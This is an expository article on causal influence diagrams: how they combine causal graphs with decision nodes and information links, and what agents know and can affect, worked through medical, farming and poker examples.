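# Causal influence diagrams as a language for what an agent knows about the effects of its actions

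## What is a causal influence diagram?

A causal influence diagram is a graph of a decision. Its nodes are variables, and its arrows show what an agent can choose, what it observes before choosing, how its choice and the rest of the world produce the results, and which results it cares about. The agent can be a person, a firm or a machine-learning system. *Progress on Causal Influence Diagrams*, by Everitt, Carey and colleagues, summarizes the contents as the agent's decisions, its objectives, the causal relationships in its environment and the limits on its information.

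Causal influence diagrams combine two older kinds of diagram. Causal graphs, from statistics and computer science, show what affects what but don't include anyone making a choice. Influence diagrams, from decision analysis, include choices, but their arrows don't have to represent causes. A small medical example shows how the two fit together.

A patient may have an infection, G, with probability 0.3. A test, T, comes back positive with probability 0.9 if the patient is infected and 0.2 if not. The doctor sees the test result but not the infection, and then chooses whether to treat; call that choice A. Some time later the patient has a health score, U, which depends on the infection and the treatment:

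| | Infected | Healthy |
|---|---|---|
| Treated | 80 | 60 |
| Untreated | 20 | 100 |

Treatment helps an infected patient and harms a healthy one, so the doctor would like to know G but can observe only T. In these diagrams, T is called the signal, A the action, and U the outcome. Here the outcome is also the utility, the quantity the doctor wants to be high. The diagram has four arrows: G → T, G → U, A → U and T → A. The last is a different kind of arrow because it represents what the doctor knows when choosing an action.

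### Graphs and joint distributions

Without the doctor, the diagram is an ordinary causal graph. Such a graph is directed, meaning that every connection has an arrowhead, and acyclic, meaning that following the arrows forwards never leads back to the starting point. A variable's parents are the variables with arrows into it, and its children are the variables its own arrows point to. Its descendants are all the variables that can be reached from it by following arrows forwards, and its ancestors are all those from which it can be reached. In the medical diagram, the parents of U are G and A. The descendants of G are T, A and U, while the only descendant of A is U.

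The graph becomes a probability model once each variable has a distribution conditional on its parents. Multiplying these together gives the joint distribution, that is, the probability of every combination of values:

$$P(x_1,\dots,x_n)=\prod_{i=1}^{n}P(x_i\mid \mathrm{pa}_i)$$

where $\mathrm{pa}_i$ stands for the values of the parents of $x_i$. For the infection and the test this is P(G)P(T | G). Out of 100 patients, on average 27 are infected and test positive, 3 are infected and test negative, 14 are healthy and test positive, and 56 are healthy and test negative.

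With two variables, the factorisation doesn't reduce the number of probabilities needed, but it can in larger graphs. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) uses an example from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, in which a burglar or a small earthquake can set off an alarm, and the alarm affects whether the security company calls. These four yes-or-no variables have 16 combinations, so an unrestricted joint distribution needs 15 separate numbers. The factorised one, P(burglar) P(earthquake) P(alarm | burglar, earthquake) P(call | alarm), needs eight.

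Everitt and colleagues use "graph" for the arrows alone and "model" for the arrows together with the numbers. The distinction matters because many conclusions follow from the graph whatever the numbers are. The most useful of these are about independence.

### Reading independence off the graph

Learning the value of a third variable can make two dependent variables independent, or the other way round. Three small patterns cover every case.

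In a chain such as burglar → alarm → call, the first and last variables are dependent when the middle one is unknown, so a call from the security company is evidence of a burglar. The call gives no further evidence of a burglar to someone who already knows that the alarm went off, because a burglar can affect the call only through the alarm.

In a fork, the middle variable is a common cause of the other two. Suppose a gene causes both a desire to smoke and lung cancer, and smoking itself does no harm. Lung cancer would then be more common among smokers than non-smokers, but if we compared only people who have the gene, or only people who lack it, smokers and non-smokers would have the same rate of lung cancer.

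A collider has two arrows meeting in the middle, as in burglar → alarm ← earthquake. Here, knowing the middle variable creates a dependence instead of removing one. Burglars and earthquakes are independent, but once we know the alarm is ringing, learning of an earthquake makes a burglar less likely because the earthquake explains the alarm. Knowing a descendant of the alarm, such as the call, has a similar effect because the call is evidence about the alarm.

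The general test, d-separation, applies these patterns along whole paths. A path can follow each arrow in either direction. A set Z of known variables blocks a path if the path contains a chain or a fork whose middle variable is in Z, or a collider whose middle variable and descendants are all outside Z. Z d-separates X and Y if it blocks every path between them.

Hammond, Fox and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning about Causality in Games*, work through a graph of four variables with arrows C → A, C → D, D → A and D → B. Knowing D separates A from B because it blocks both paths between them, the fork A ← D → B and the longer path A ← C → D → B, where D is the middle of a chain. Knowing only C does not separate them, because the fork stays open.

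If Z d-separates X from Y, then X and Y are independent given Z in every model that fits the graph. If Z does not d-separate them, they are dependent given Z in at least one such model, but in others they may still be independent because the parameters happen to cancel. A missing arrow therefore implies an independence, while an arrow that is present only allows for a dependence.

### Observing a variable and setting it

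The arrows described so far need to be causal only when somebody directly changes a variable, which Pearl calls an intervention and writes with the operator "do".

Of every 100 patients, 41 test positive, and 27 of those 41 are infected. Observing a positive result therefore raises the probability of infection from 0.3 to about 0.66. Suppose instead that a clerk types "positive" on every report, whatever the laboratory found. Because the clerk has set T, a positive report leaves the probability of infection at 0.3. In symbols, P(G = infected | T = positive) is about 0.66 and P(G = infected | do(T = positive)) is 0.3.

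The rule behind the second number is simple. An intervention that forces variables Y to values y removes the factors belonging to Y from the product and leaves every other factor alone:

$$P(v\mid do(Y=y))=\prod_{V\notin Y}P(v\mid \mathrm{pa}_V)$$

for all combinations of values that agree with y, and zero for the rest. On the graph, this amounts to deleting the arrows into Y. The effects of the intervention can then travel forwards to descendants but never back to ancestors. There are also gentler interventions, called soft, which put a new conditional distribution in place of the old one. A new test kit with fewer false positives would be a soft intervention on T, since the result would still depend on the infection.

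The rule only works if the arrows point the right way, and probabilities alone cannot determine their direction. The same 100 patients also fit a graph with the arrow reversed, T → G, in which 41% of tests are positive and the chance of infection is 0.66 after a positive result and 0.05 after a negative one. The two models have the same joint distribution, so they make the same predictions for anyone who only observes. Their predictions differ when the clerk types "positive" on the report, because in the reversed model this would cause infections. Hammond, Everitt and colleagues use the example of a sprinkler and a lawn in an introductory post for the Causal Incentives Working Group to show that nobody can tell from the joint distribution alone which factor an intervention should replace.

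Decisions are interventions, so anyone choosing an action needs to know about causes. Heckerman and Shachter (1994), in *A Decision-Based View of Causality*, illustrate this with smoking. Two people may accept the same correlation between smoking and lung cancer but disagree about its cause. One believes that smoking causes the cancer, and so expects that taking up smoking will raise the risk, while the other believes that a gene causes both and expects no change.

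In *Decision-Theoretic Foundations for Causal Reasoning* (1995), Heckerman and Shachter raised a difficulty with taking "intervention" as a basic notion. An ideal intervention forces one variable and affects others only through that one. They imagine giving a person a large sum of money and telling them that it is stolen. If the person does not care where money comes from, this is an intervention on whether they feel wealthy, and one could use it to learn the effect of wealth on happiness. For most people it is not, because knowing about the theft would affect their happiness directly. To classify the act, one must therefore already know some of the causal facts that the intervention was supposed to define. Heckerman and Shachter responded by starting with the agent's available decisions and defining cause from there. Later work on these diagrams still usually uses Pearl's notion of intervention,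 and the circularity does little harm to someone who only wants to calculate with a causal graph and not to define causation by it.

### Structural equations and background variables

A conditional probability such as "positive with probability 0.9 if infected" leaves open where the remaining uncertainty comes from. A structural equation moves it into a variable of its own:

$$x=f_x(\mathrm{pa}_x,\varepsilon_x)$$

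Here $f_x$ is a deterministic function, and $\varepsilon_x$ is a background variable, which has no causes in the model and stands for everything that affects x apart from the listed parents. A structural causal model consists of one such equation for each variable and a probability distribution over the background variables.

Pearl calls a background variable "exogenous". The word can be confusing here because it can also mean that the agent's choice doesn't affect the variable. In the model, the infection causes the test result, so the result is not a background variable, but nothing the doctor does after reading the report can change it.

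For the test, the background variable could be the type of sample. With probability 0.2 the sample always gives a positive result, with probability 0.7 it gives the correct result, and with probability 0.1 it always gives a negative result. An infected patient then tests positive with probability 0.2 + 0.7 = 0.9 and a healthy one with probability 0.2, as required.

The extra detail makes it possible to answer questions about what would have happened. Suppose an infected patient tested positive. Would the same patient have tested positive if healthy? Hammond and Fox's paper sets out Pearl's three steps for answering such a question: update the background variables on what actually happened, make the hypothetical change, and compute the result. The observation rules out the "always negative" kind of sample and leaves "always positive" and "matches the infection" in the ratio 2 to 7. Only the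 "always positive" kind would have given a positive result in a healthy patient, so the probability is 2/9, or about 0.22.

That answer depends on the equation chosen, and the original probabilities do not determine the equation. Suppose instead that 10% of samples always test positive, 80% give the correct result whether or not the patient is infected, and 10% always give the wrong result. The test is again positive for 90% of infected and 20% of healthy patients, so no experiment that sets G and records T could distinguish the two versions. But the answer to the question drops to 1/9. Structural equations can express more than conditional probabilities, but writing them down requires more assumptions.

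Pearl arranges the three types of model in a hierarchy, which Hammond and colleagues follow. A Bayesian network, a graph with conditional probabilities, supports predictions from observations. If its arrows are causal, it also supports predictions about interventions. Adding structural equations allows it to support counterfactuals as well.

### Adding the agent

A causal influence diagram is a causal graph whose nodes are sorted into three types. Decision nodes, usually drawn as rectangles, are variables whose values the agent chooses. Utility nodes, usually diamonds, take numerical values that the agent wants to be high. The remaining variables are chance nodes, drawn with rounded outlines. In the medical diagram, A is a decision node, U is a utility node, and G and T are chance nodes.

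The arrows come in two types. An arrow into a chance or utility node stands for causal influence, as in a causal graph. An arrow into a decision node, often dashed, is an information link, which means that the agent knows the variable at its tail when making the decision. There is a link T → A because the doctor has read the report, but no link from G to A because the doctor has no direct knowledge of the infection.

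*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) formally defines a causal influence diagram as a directed acyclic graph whose nodes fall into these three classes and whose utility nodes have no children. It calls chance nodes "structure nodes". The 2019 paper allowed utility nodes to have children, because forbidding this makes some situations awkward to draw, such as sequential problems in which rewards arrive along the way. This difference doesn't matter for a single decision like the doctor's.

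Unlike the other nodes, a decision node comes without a probability distribution. The model contains P(G), P(T | G) and the table of health scores, but it doesn't specify how often the doctor treats. The agent supplies that part with a policy, a rule π(a | t) that gives an action, or a probability for each action, for every value of the signal. With two test results and two actions, the doctor has four deterministic policies: treat everyone, treat no one, treat only those who test positive, or treat only those who test negative. Other policies mix these, for example by treating half of the patients with a positive test.

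Once the doctor has a policy, every node has a distribution and the diagram is an ordinary causal Bayesian network. The policy's expected utility is the average health score in that network:

$$\mathrm{EU}(\pi)=\sum_{g,t,a}P(g)\,P(t\mid g)\,\pi(a\mid t)\,u(g,a)$$

where u(g, a) is the entry in the table. An infected patient who tests positive, for instance, turns up with probability 0.27, and under the policy of treating those who test positive this case contributes 0.27 × 80 = 21.6 to the sum. An optimal policy is one for which the sum is as large as possible. When a diagram has several utility nodes, the agent maximises the expected value of their total.

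The independence test now covers the doctor's behaviour too. Two paths connect the infection to the treatment, the chain G → T → A and the path G → U ← A. Knowing the test result T blocks the chain, and U is a collider that blocks the other path as long as the outcome is unknown. So for a colleague who has seen the test result, the doctor's decision to treat is no further evidence of infection, whatever the policy. But if the colleague also learns that the patient scored above 70, the treatment reveals whether the patient was infected, because only infected patients who were treated and healthy patients who were not treated score that high.

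### The structural causal influence model

The same step from probabilities to equations is available for diagrams with an agent. Everitt and colleagues define a structural causal influence model as a tuple

$$\mathcal{M}=\langle \mathcal{G},\mathcal{E},\mathbf{F},P\rangle$$

in which $\mathcal{G}$ is a causal influence diagram (the script letter has nothing to do with the infection G), $\mathcal{E}$ contains one background variable for each node, $\mathbf{F}$ contains one structural function for each node that is not a decision, and P is a probability distribution under which the background variables are independent of one another. They credit the idea to the statistician Philip Dawid, who in 2002 called it a functional influence diagram.

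In the medical case, $\mathcal{G}$ is the diagram with its four arrows. The function for G copies its background variable, which is "infected" with probability 0.3. The function for T combines the infection with the type of sample. The function for U looks up the score in the table and ignores its background variable, because G and A fully determine the score. The treatment A has a background variable but no function. A policy supplies the function, and the background variable lets the doctor randomise. Adding the policy π to $\mathbf{F}$ gives a structural causal model, $\mathcal{M}_\pi$, to which all of Pearl's methods for interventions and counterfactuals apply.

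The assumption that the background variables are independent rules out hidden common causes. If older patients were more likely to be infected and also had lower health scores with or without an infection, age would need its own node, with arrows to G and to U.

### Where the name comes from

Ronald Howard and James Matheson invented influence diagrams while working on large practical decision problems. In *Influence Diagram Retrospective* (2005), they date the invention to the mid-1970s and describe the diagram as a replacement for decision trees, which are awkward to manipulate and draw a branch for every possible sequence of choices and events. Their original paper circulated for decades as a 1981 technical report. It had never appeared in the archival literature, so the journal *Decision Analysis* printed it in 2005 (Horvitz, 2005, *From the Guest Editor*).

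The arrows in those diagrams had two meanings, information and relevance. Howard and Matheson's *Influence Diagrams* treats encoding probabilistic dependence as one of the most perplexing parts of deciding under uncertainty, and arrows into chance nodes were a way to do it. As Heckerman and Shachter describe it, the analyst asks the decision maker to order the variables and then, for each variable, to name the earlier ones that, once known, make the other earlier ones irrelevant to it. The direction of an arrow therefore depends on the order. A doctor who lists the test before the infection gets T → G, which is a correct summary of that doctor's beliefs.

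The diagrams became more popular among decision analysts than among computer scientists. Pearl (2005), in *Influence Diagrams – Historical and Personal Perspectives*, attributes their mild influence on automated reasoning to the lack of a formal basis for features such as explicit encoding of independence and efficient inference. Research focused instead on Bayesian networks, which had those features by definition.

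The term "causal influence diagram" comes from Heckerman and Shachter's 1994 paper. They wrote that decision analysts had avoided talk of causes largely because nobody had offered a precise definition, so they proposed one. Under their definition, an influence diagram is causal if, roughly, the agent's choices can change a variable only by changing its parents. This condition constrains only the variables that the agent can affect. The doctor's treatment affects neither the infection nor the test, so the medical diagram would still count as causal with T → G in place of G → T.

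In 2019 Everitt and colleagues, most of them at the AI company DeepMind, adopted the name and tightened the condition, requiring every arrow except the information links to represent a causal influence. They used the diagrams to work out what a system trained to maximise some objective would have reason to observe or influence, whereas decision analysts had used them to help somebody decide. Their running example was software that recommends a daily calorie intake to improve a user's fitness. The best recommendation depends on how active the user is, which the software cannot measure, so it relies on a step count from a fitness tracker. The diagram has the same shape as the doctor's, with activity in place of the infection and the step count in place of the test.

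## When does a variable count as known to the agent?

When an agent makes a decision, it knows the values of the decision node's parents and of no other variable in the diagram. Apart from any randomising, its policy can depend only on those values. *Representing and Solving Decision Problems with Limited Information* (Lauritzen and Nilsson, 2001) defines the parents slightly more carefully, as exactly the variables whose values the decision maker knows and takes into account.

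The phrase "takes into account" matters because a link can be missing either because the agent never learns the value, as with the doctor and the infection, or because it learns the value and doesn't use it. If a hospital forbids its doctors to consider a patient's insurance when choosing a treatment, the diagram has no link from insurance to treatment, even though the doctors can read the insurance status in the file.

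The rule excludes the policy of treating only the infected patients. This policy would give better results than anything the doctor can do, but it is not a policy for the medical diagram because G is not a parent of A. The doctor also cannot use the health score U to decide, because the treatment affects U and a link from U back to A would create a cycle.

### Observing, inferring and having a model

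In ordinary speech, the doctor knows that the test was positive, that the patient is probably infected, and that the test misses one infection in ten, but only the test result has an information link. The doctor infers the probability of infection from that result. This inference requires the test's error rate, which is part of the model.

*Probabilistic decision graphs for optimization under uncertainty* (Jensen and Nielsen, 2013) has a poker example that separates what a player observes, what they can estimate, and what they assume about the opponent. The player must call or fold after two rounds of exchanging cards. They have seen their own hand, counted how many cards the opponent exchanged in each round, and just watched her call. Each of these observations has an information link into the decision. The opponent's hand has no such link, but the player can estimate it from what she did.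 The estimate requires some idea of how she plays, such as how often she calls with a weak hand. That idea goes into the conditional probabilities for her actions and has no node of its own, so no information link can be drawn from it.

The standard way of finding the best policy uses the graph, all the probabilities and the utilities, so it assumes that the agent already has them. Heckerman and Shachter treat the probabilities as the decision maker's own. But only whoever works out the policy needs the model. A doctor who had never heard of the error rate could follow the printed instruction "treat if positive" and do as well as a colleague who had calculated that policy.

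The assumption is harder to accept with several agents. Jensen and Nielsen point out that the usual multi-agent version of these diagrams assumes that every agent knows the same model, whereas people in most real problems have private models. They describe an extension, networks of influence diagrams, in which the poker player can be unsure whether the opponent follows fixed habits or reasons about the player, and can assign a probability to each.

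### Solving the infection example

With a single decision, the agent can find the best policy by taking each value of the signal separately. For each one it computes the probability of the unobserved variables, works out the expected utility of every action, and picks the action with the highest:

$$\pi^*(t)=\arg\max_a\sum_g P(g\mid t)\,u(g,a)$$

For the doctor this gives:

| | Positive test | Negative test |
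|---|---|---|
| Probability of this result | 0.41 | 0.59 |
| Probability of infection | 0.27/0.41 = 0.659 | 0.03/0.59 = 0.051 |
| Expected score if treated | 73.2 | 61.0 |
| Expected score if untreated | 47.3 | 95.9 |

After a positive test, for instance, treatment scores 80 with probability 0.659 and 60 with probability 0.341, which averages 73.2. The doctor should treat only the patients who test positive. This policy has an expected score of 0.41 × 73.2 + 0.59 × 95.9 = 86.6, compared with 76 for treating no one, 66 for treating everyone and 55.4 for treating only those who test negative. Randomising wouldn't help, since the expected score of a mixture of two actions lies between the expected scores of the two actions.

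If p is the probability of infection, the expected score is 60 + 20p with treatment and 100 − 80p without it, so treatment is better whenever p is above 0.4. The doctor therefore needs to know only whether p is above 0.4, not its exact value.

The best action after the same signal can differ if the model is different. Another clinic could have the same graph, information link and test, but an infection rate of only 10%. A positive result there raises the probability of infection to one third. This is below 0.4, so the doctor should leave even the patients who test positive untreated.

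### Several decisions and the no-forgetting assumption

An agent that acts more than once might remember what it saw and did earlier. Influence diagrams traditionally assume that it remembers everything. Under this no-forgetting assumption, each decision has among its parents all the earlier decisions and all of their parents:

$$\mathrm{Pa}(D_j)\cup\{D_j\}\subseteq \mathrm{Pa}(D_k)\quad\text{whenever } D_j \text{ comes before } D_k$$

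Many authors leave these extra links out of the drawing and expect readers to supply them, so the visible parents of a decision are only part of what the agent knows. *Evaluating Influence Diagrams using LIMIDs* (Nilsson and Lauritzen, 2013) draws every link, so the rule about parents holds without exception.

No-forgetting lets the agent solve its decisions in reverse order. The agent first finds the best policy for its last decision, given everything it will know by then. It then treats that decision as a chance node that follows the policy, and moves to the decision before it. This works because an agent that remembers its earlier actions doesn't need to know which policies produced them.

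Some of what the agent remembers doesn't affect its best decision. When the poker player decides whether to call, their two earlier hands are irrelevant because they can see the final one. The number of cards they exchanged in the second round no longer affects either hand, but it still matters because the opponent saw that exchange before she called. If the player took no new cards, she probably suspected a strong hand, so her call suggests that she has a stronger one. Under Nilsson and Lauritzen's graphical test, the link from X to a decision D is unnecessary if D and its other parents d-separate X from every utility node that D can affect. Removing such a link doesn't lower the best expected utility.

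The remaining links can still be too many. Jensen and Nielsen describe a diagram with four decisions in which the agent knows eleven variables by the last one. If each variable has ten values, the last policy must specify an action for 10¹¹ combinations. They call this "the curse of knowing that you shall not forget". The difficulty comes at the first decision, where the agent has to anticipate what it would do in every combination. By the last decision it faces only one of them, so it doesn't need the whole table.

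### Agents with limited memory

Lauritzen and Nilsson dropped the no-forgetting assumption and called the result a limited-memory influence diagram, or LIMID. In a LIMID, the agent remembers an earlier signal or action only if a link runs from it to the current decision. *Solving Limited-Memory Influence Diagrams Using Branch-and-Bound Search* (2013) gives two reasons to limit memory. The decisions may belong to several cooperating agents who don't see everything the others do, or a single agent may accept a slightly worse strategy because it is easier to find.

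In Lauritzen and Nilsson's example, a farmer raises a pig for four months and then sells it, for 1,000 Danish kroner if it is healthy and 300 if it has a certain disease. In each of the first three months a vet tests the pig, and it may then get an injection costing 100 kroner. The test detects the disease in 80% of sick pigs and gives a false alarm in 10% of healthy ones. A pig starts out sick with probability 0.1. From one month to the next, a healthy pig falls ill with probability 0.2, or 0.1 if injected, and a sick pig stays sick with probability 0.9, or 0.5 if injected.

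A farmer who keeps records knows all the earlier tests and injections, while one who keeps none knows only the current test result and the pig's age. In the diagram, the farmer without records has three information links, one from each month's test to that month's injection. No-forgetting adds six more, from earlier tests and injections to later injections. At the third visit, the farmer with records could have seen any of 32 combinations of tests and injections, and the farmer without records has only one of two test results to go on.

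Suppose neither farmer injects in the first month and the second test is positive. The farmer without records puts the probability of disease at 0.75. The one with records puts it at 0.90 if the first test was also positive, but at 0.69 if it was negative. Their best strategies differ accordingly:

| | Without records | With records |
|---|---|---|
| Month 1 | Never inject | Never inject |
| Month 2 | Inject if the current test is positive | Inject if the first two tests are both positive |
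| Month 3 | Inject if the current test is positive | Inject if the current test is positive, or the first two both were |
| Expected value (kroner) | 727 | 729 |

Here the records add only two kroner per pig. Never injecting gives 669 kroner and always injecting gives 586, so most of the benefit comes from using the current test sensibly.

Forgetting makes each policy smaller, but it can make the best combination of policies harder to find. A farmer with no records must interpret the third test in light of what they would usually have done before. By the probabilities above, a positive third test means a 77% chance of disease if the farmer's policy was to inject after a positive second test, and an 84% chance if the policy was never to inject. Here the difference doesn't change the decision, because an injection in the third month is worth its cost whenever the chance of disease is above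 one in seven. In other problems it can, and then the best policies for earlier and later decisions depend on each other, so working backwards is no longer enough to find them. *Solving Limited Memory Influence Diagrams* (2011) proves that finding the best strategy in a LIMID is NP-complete, even if there is at most one path between any two nodes and no variable has more than three values. Nobody knows a method for NP-complete problems that is fast in every case.

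Lauritzen and Nilsson instead start with any strategy and improve one policy at a time. Starting from injections at random, worth 644, their method raises the value to 667, then 690, then 727, after which no single change helps. They could check that 727 was the best possible because there are only 64 deterministic strategies. In other problems the method can stop before it reaches the best strategy. For example, suppose an agent presses a left or right button twice, without remembering the first press, and receives 10 for left twice, 20 for right twice and nothing for a mixture. If the method starts with left twice, changing either press alone reduces the reward to nothing, so it never reaches right twice.

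An agent can lose a lot by forgetting its own earlier choice. *On Imperfect Recall in Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams* (Fox, MacDermott and colleagues, 2023) describes a game of matching pennies, in which two players each choose heads or tails and one of them wins if the choices match. One player, Bob, has to submit his choice in advance and confirm it on the day, and he loses automatically if the two disagree. If he remembers his first choice, he can toss a coin for it and then repeat it. If he forgets, tossing a coin each time makes him forfeit half the time, while always choosing heads makes him predictable. The paper shows that this game has no equilibrium if the players randomise separately at each decision. One solution is for Bob to toss a single coin at the start and make both choices depend on it. This adds a node for the coin to the diagram, with links into both decisions. Bob therefore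 needs access to the result on both days, which restores some of the memory he lacked.

There is also something an agent can fail to know that no information link represents, namely which decision it is facing. The standard example is a driver who passes two exits and cannot tell at either one whether she has already passed the other. Taking the first exit is worth 0, taking the second is worth 4, and driving on past both is worth 1. If she could recognise the exits, she would take the second and get 4. Since she can't, she must use the same rule at both. If she drives on with probability q each time, her expected payoff is

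$$4q(1-q)+q^2=4q-3q^2$$

which is highest at q = 2/3, where it equals 4/3. Unlike the doctor, she gains by randomising, because either deterministic rule would give her at most 1.

Fox and colleagues call an agent like this absent-minded, and distinguish it from a forgetful one, like Bob, who knows which decision he is making but not what he did before. An ordinary diagram represents both agents the same way, with two decision nodes and no link between them. To show the difference, Fox and colleagues add a node for each decision rule and give the absent-minded agent one rule shared by both decisions. *Equilibrium Refinements for Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams* (2021) instead uses a single decision node for the rule and a separate chance node for each time the agent applies it.

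### When the agent must act in order to observe

An information link is either present or absent, but what an agent observes often depends on what it did earlier. Suppose the doctor has to order the test to get a result. With the link T → A, the doctor would know the result whether or not they ordered the test, and removing the link would hide the result in both cases.

The usual repair, which Jensen and Nielsen describe, is to separate the result from the report of it. Let B be the decision whether to order the test, and let R be a report with three possible values:

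$$R=\begin{cases}T & \text{if the doctor orders the test}\\ \text{no result} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The diagram now has arrows from T and B to R, information links from R and B to A, and a utility node for the cost of the test. The rule about parents still holds, because the doctor always knows the value of R when choosing a treatment, even if that value is "no result". Since "no result" comes only from the doctor's choice, it is no evidence about the infection, so the probability of infection stays at 0.3. This is below the threshold of 0.4, and the doctor leaves the patient untreated. The test is worth ordering if the better treatment decisions are worth its cost.

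The repair is correct, but it makes standard algorithms compute the best treatment for cases that can't occur. The treatment decision now has two parents, one with two values and one with three, which makes six combinations. Only three of them are possible, because the report is "no result" exactly when the doctor didn't order the test.

The number of impossible cases grows quickly, as in the well-known used-car problem that Qi, Zhang and Poole (2013) examine in *Solving Asymmetric Decision Problems with Influence Diagrams*. The buyer can test the steering, test the fuel and electrical systems together, test the transmission, or test nothing. The buyer can pay for a second test, of the differential, only after testing the transmission. With "no result" added wherever necessary, the final decision whether to buy must cover 96 combinations of tests and results, of which only 12 are possible.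 The decision about the second test must cover 16, of which 8 are possible, and in 6 of those 8 the buyer has no choice to make because the differential test isn't available. Qi and colleagues attach to each decision a list of the options available in each situation, and convert the diagram into a decision tree that leaves out the impossible cases.

The problem gets worse if the agent can also choose the order of the tests. With two tests, Jensen and Nielsen's version has two places in the sequence where the doctor can run either test or none, each followed by one of five possible reports: positive or negative for each test, or no result. Three options and five reports make 15 combinations for each place and 225 for both. With three tests and three places, four options and seven reports would make 28³, or 21,952. The tables must also ensure that running the same test twice gives the same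 answer. Jensen and Nielsen describe the representation for more than two tests as "quite inhuman". The arrows are also no longer much help to a reader, because the tables contain the information about which test leads to which result.

Decision trees avoid the artificial values, because a branch without the test has no result on it. But Howard and Matheson replaced them with influence diagrams partly because of the trees' size. Bielza and Shenoy (1999), in *A Comparison of Graphical Techniques for Asymmetric Decision Problems*, compare several compromises using the example of a power company choosing between a conventional and an advanced reactor. The company can first test the advanced reactor's components, and a bad result would lead the regulator to forbid building it. One compromise keeps the influence diagram but replaces the table at each node with a small tree that omits impossible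 cases. Bielza and Shenoy's main concern is that the same fact then appears in several places. For example, the user has to record that there is no result without a test at both the test result and the choice of reactor, and keep the two consistent.

Other notations put more of this structure back into the graph. *Representing and Solving Asymmetric Bayesian Decision Problems* (Nielsen and Jensen, 2000) proposes asymmetric influence diagrams, which show directly how the problem changes with earlier choices. Unconstrained influence diagrams, which Jensen and Nielsen's survey explains, have one node for each test and one for its result, and don't fix the order of the decisions. The agent can observe a result once it has made all the decisions that lead to it. This notation removes the duplicated options and reports, but a strategy must specify which decision to make next as well as what to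 choose.

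## When does a variable count as exogenous to the agent's choice?

A variable is exogenous to a choice if it would take the same value whatever the agent chose. For example, a doctor's choice of treatment can't change whether the patient was infected beforehand. The health score is not exogenous because it depends on the treatment, and an infected patient scores 80 with treatment and 20 without.

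Two quicker tests use only the graph. The first checks whether the variable has any parents, and the second checks whether it is a descendant of the decision. These tests are easy to confuse with each other and with the question of whether the choice would change the variable, because all three give the same answer for the infection. G has no parents, no directed path leads to it from A, and treatment would not change it. The answers differ for the test result, T, which has a parent, the infection, but is not a descendant of the treatment and would not change with it.

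A variable is exogenous in Pearl's sense if it has no parents, which depends on how much the modeller includes in the graph. If we added a node for the patient's contact with infected people and drew an arrow from it to G, the infection would have a parent, but the doctor would have no more influence over it than before. The descendant test comes closer to identifying what the doctor can influence, though it can give the wrong answer if the graph leaves something out.

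An exogenous variable can be correlated with the action. If a doctor treats exactly those patients who test positive, the test result predicts the treatment perfectly, but it is still exogenous because treating a patient doesn't change their result.

### Acts, states and consequences

Heckerman and Shachter based their account on three notions from the statistician Leonard Savage: acts, states of the world, and consequences. In Savage's example, somebody has broken five good eggs into a bowl and you must decide what to do with a sixth, which may be bad. The acts are breaking it into the bowl, breaking it into a saucer to inspect it, and throwing it away. The state of the world is the condition of the sixth egg, and the consequence is what you end up with, such as a six-egg omelette or five ruined eggs. The act and the state together determine the consequence, so you are uncertain about the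 consequence only because you are uncertain about the state. The doctor's table of health scores has the same form, with "infected" and "healthy" as the states.

Sometimes nobody can observe the state, even afterwards. Heckerman and Shachter consider a smoker who can continue or quit and who may or may not get cancer. There are four states: the smoker gets cancer only by continuing, only by quitting, either way, or neither way. A smoker who quits and stays healthy never learns whether continuing would have led to cancer. With a acts and c possible consequences, there are at most $c^a$ states to distinguish. (A variable whose values are patterns like these is a mapping variable.)

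Let x[s, d] be the value of x in state s if the agent chooses d. Then x is unresponsive to the decision if the agent believes that

$$x[s,d_1]=x[s,d_2]$$

for every possible state s and every pair of choices d₁ and d₂. In 1994 Heckerman and Shachter called the collection of all such variables the fixed set. For the doctor's treatment, it contains the infection, the test result and the type of sample.

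A variable is responsive if two choices give it different values in at least one possible state. This condition is much weaker than controllability. *Structural Controllability and Observability in Influence Diagrams* (2013) calls a node controllable only if somebody can set it to any value, directly or through other nodes. The doctor's choice affects an infected patient's score, for example, but neither option can raise it to 100.

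A decision often affects one variable only through another. Suppose a doctor recommends for or against a drug, and the patient takes it or doesn't, then recovers or doesn't. Each of the two recommendations could lead to any of four combinations of drug-taking and recovery, which gives 16 conceivable states. Heckerman and Shachter rule out the four in which the recommendation changes whether the patient recovers without changing whether the patient takes the drug.

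They say in such a case that x is unresponsive to the decisions D "in states limited by" Y, which means that for every possible state and every pair of choices

$$Y[s,d_1]=Y[s,d_2]\;\Rightarrow\; x[s,d_1]=x[s,d_2]$$

In the 1994 paper's terms, x belongs to the conditional fixed set given Y, written F(D | Y). Checking this means comparing what would happen under two choices that lead to the same Y. This differs from conditioning on an observation of Y, which the agent may be unable to make before choosing because Y can itself depend on the choice.

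A set of variables C is then a cause of x with respect to the decisions D if x is unresponsive to D in states limited by C, and no proper subset of C meets this condition. Taking the drug is therefore a cause of recovery with respect to the recommendation. The recommendation itself is also a cause, because nothing can vary with a decision while that decision stays the same. If x is unresponsive to D, the empty set meets the condition, so x has no causes with respect to D.

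### What a missing path guarantees

To connect these definitions to the graph, Heckerman and Shachter defined a causal influence diagram in 1994 as an influence diagram in which every chance variable x belongs to F(D | Pa(x)). This means that if two choices would give all of x's parents the same values, they would also give x the same value. Whoever draws the diagram has to check this condition one variable at a time.

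These local checks imply that if every directed path in the graph from the decisions to x passes through at least one member of a set C of chance variables, then x is unresponsive to the decisions in states limited by C.

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose that in some state two choices give every member of C the same value but give x different values. x can differ only if one of its parents does, so at least one parent also differs. That parent is not in C, because the members of C don't differ. If it is a chance variable, one of its own parents must differ too, and so on backwards through the graph. The graph is finite and has no cycles, so the search must end. It can't end at a chance variable without parents, because the definition gives such a variable the same value under every choice, so it must end at a decision. The variables found along the way then form a directed path from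 that decision to x with no member of C on it, which contradicts the assumption that C blocks every path.

If no directed path runs from a decision to x, the empty set blocks all such paths, so x is unresponsive to the decision. In a causal influence diagram, every chance or utility variable that is not a descendant of a decision is therefore exogenous to it. The same proof works for the structural causal influence models of Everitt and colleagues if we treat each setting of the background variables as a state, because the structural functions then determine every variable from its parents.

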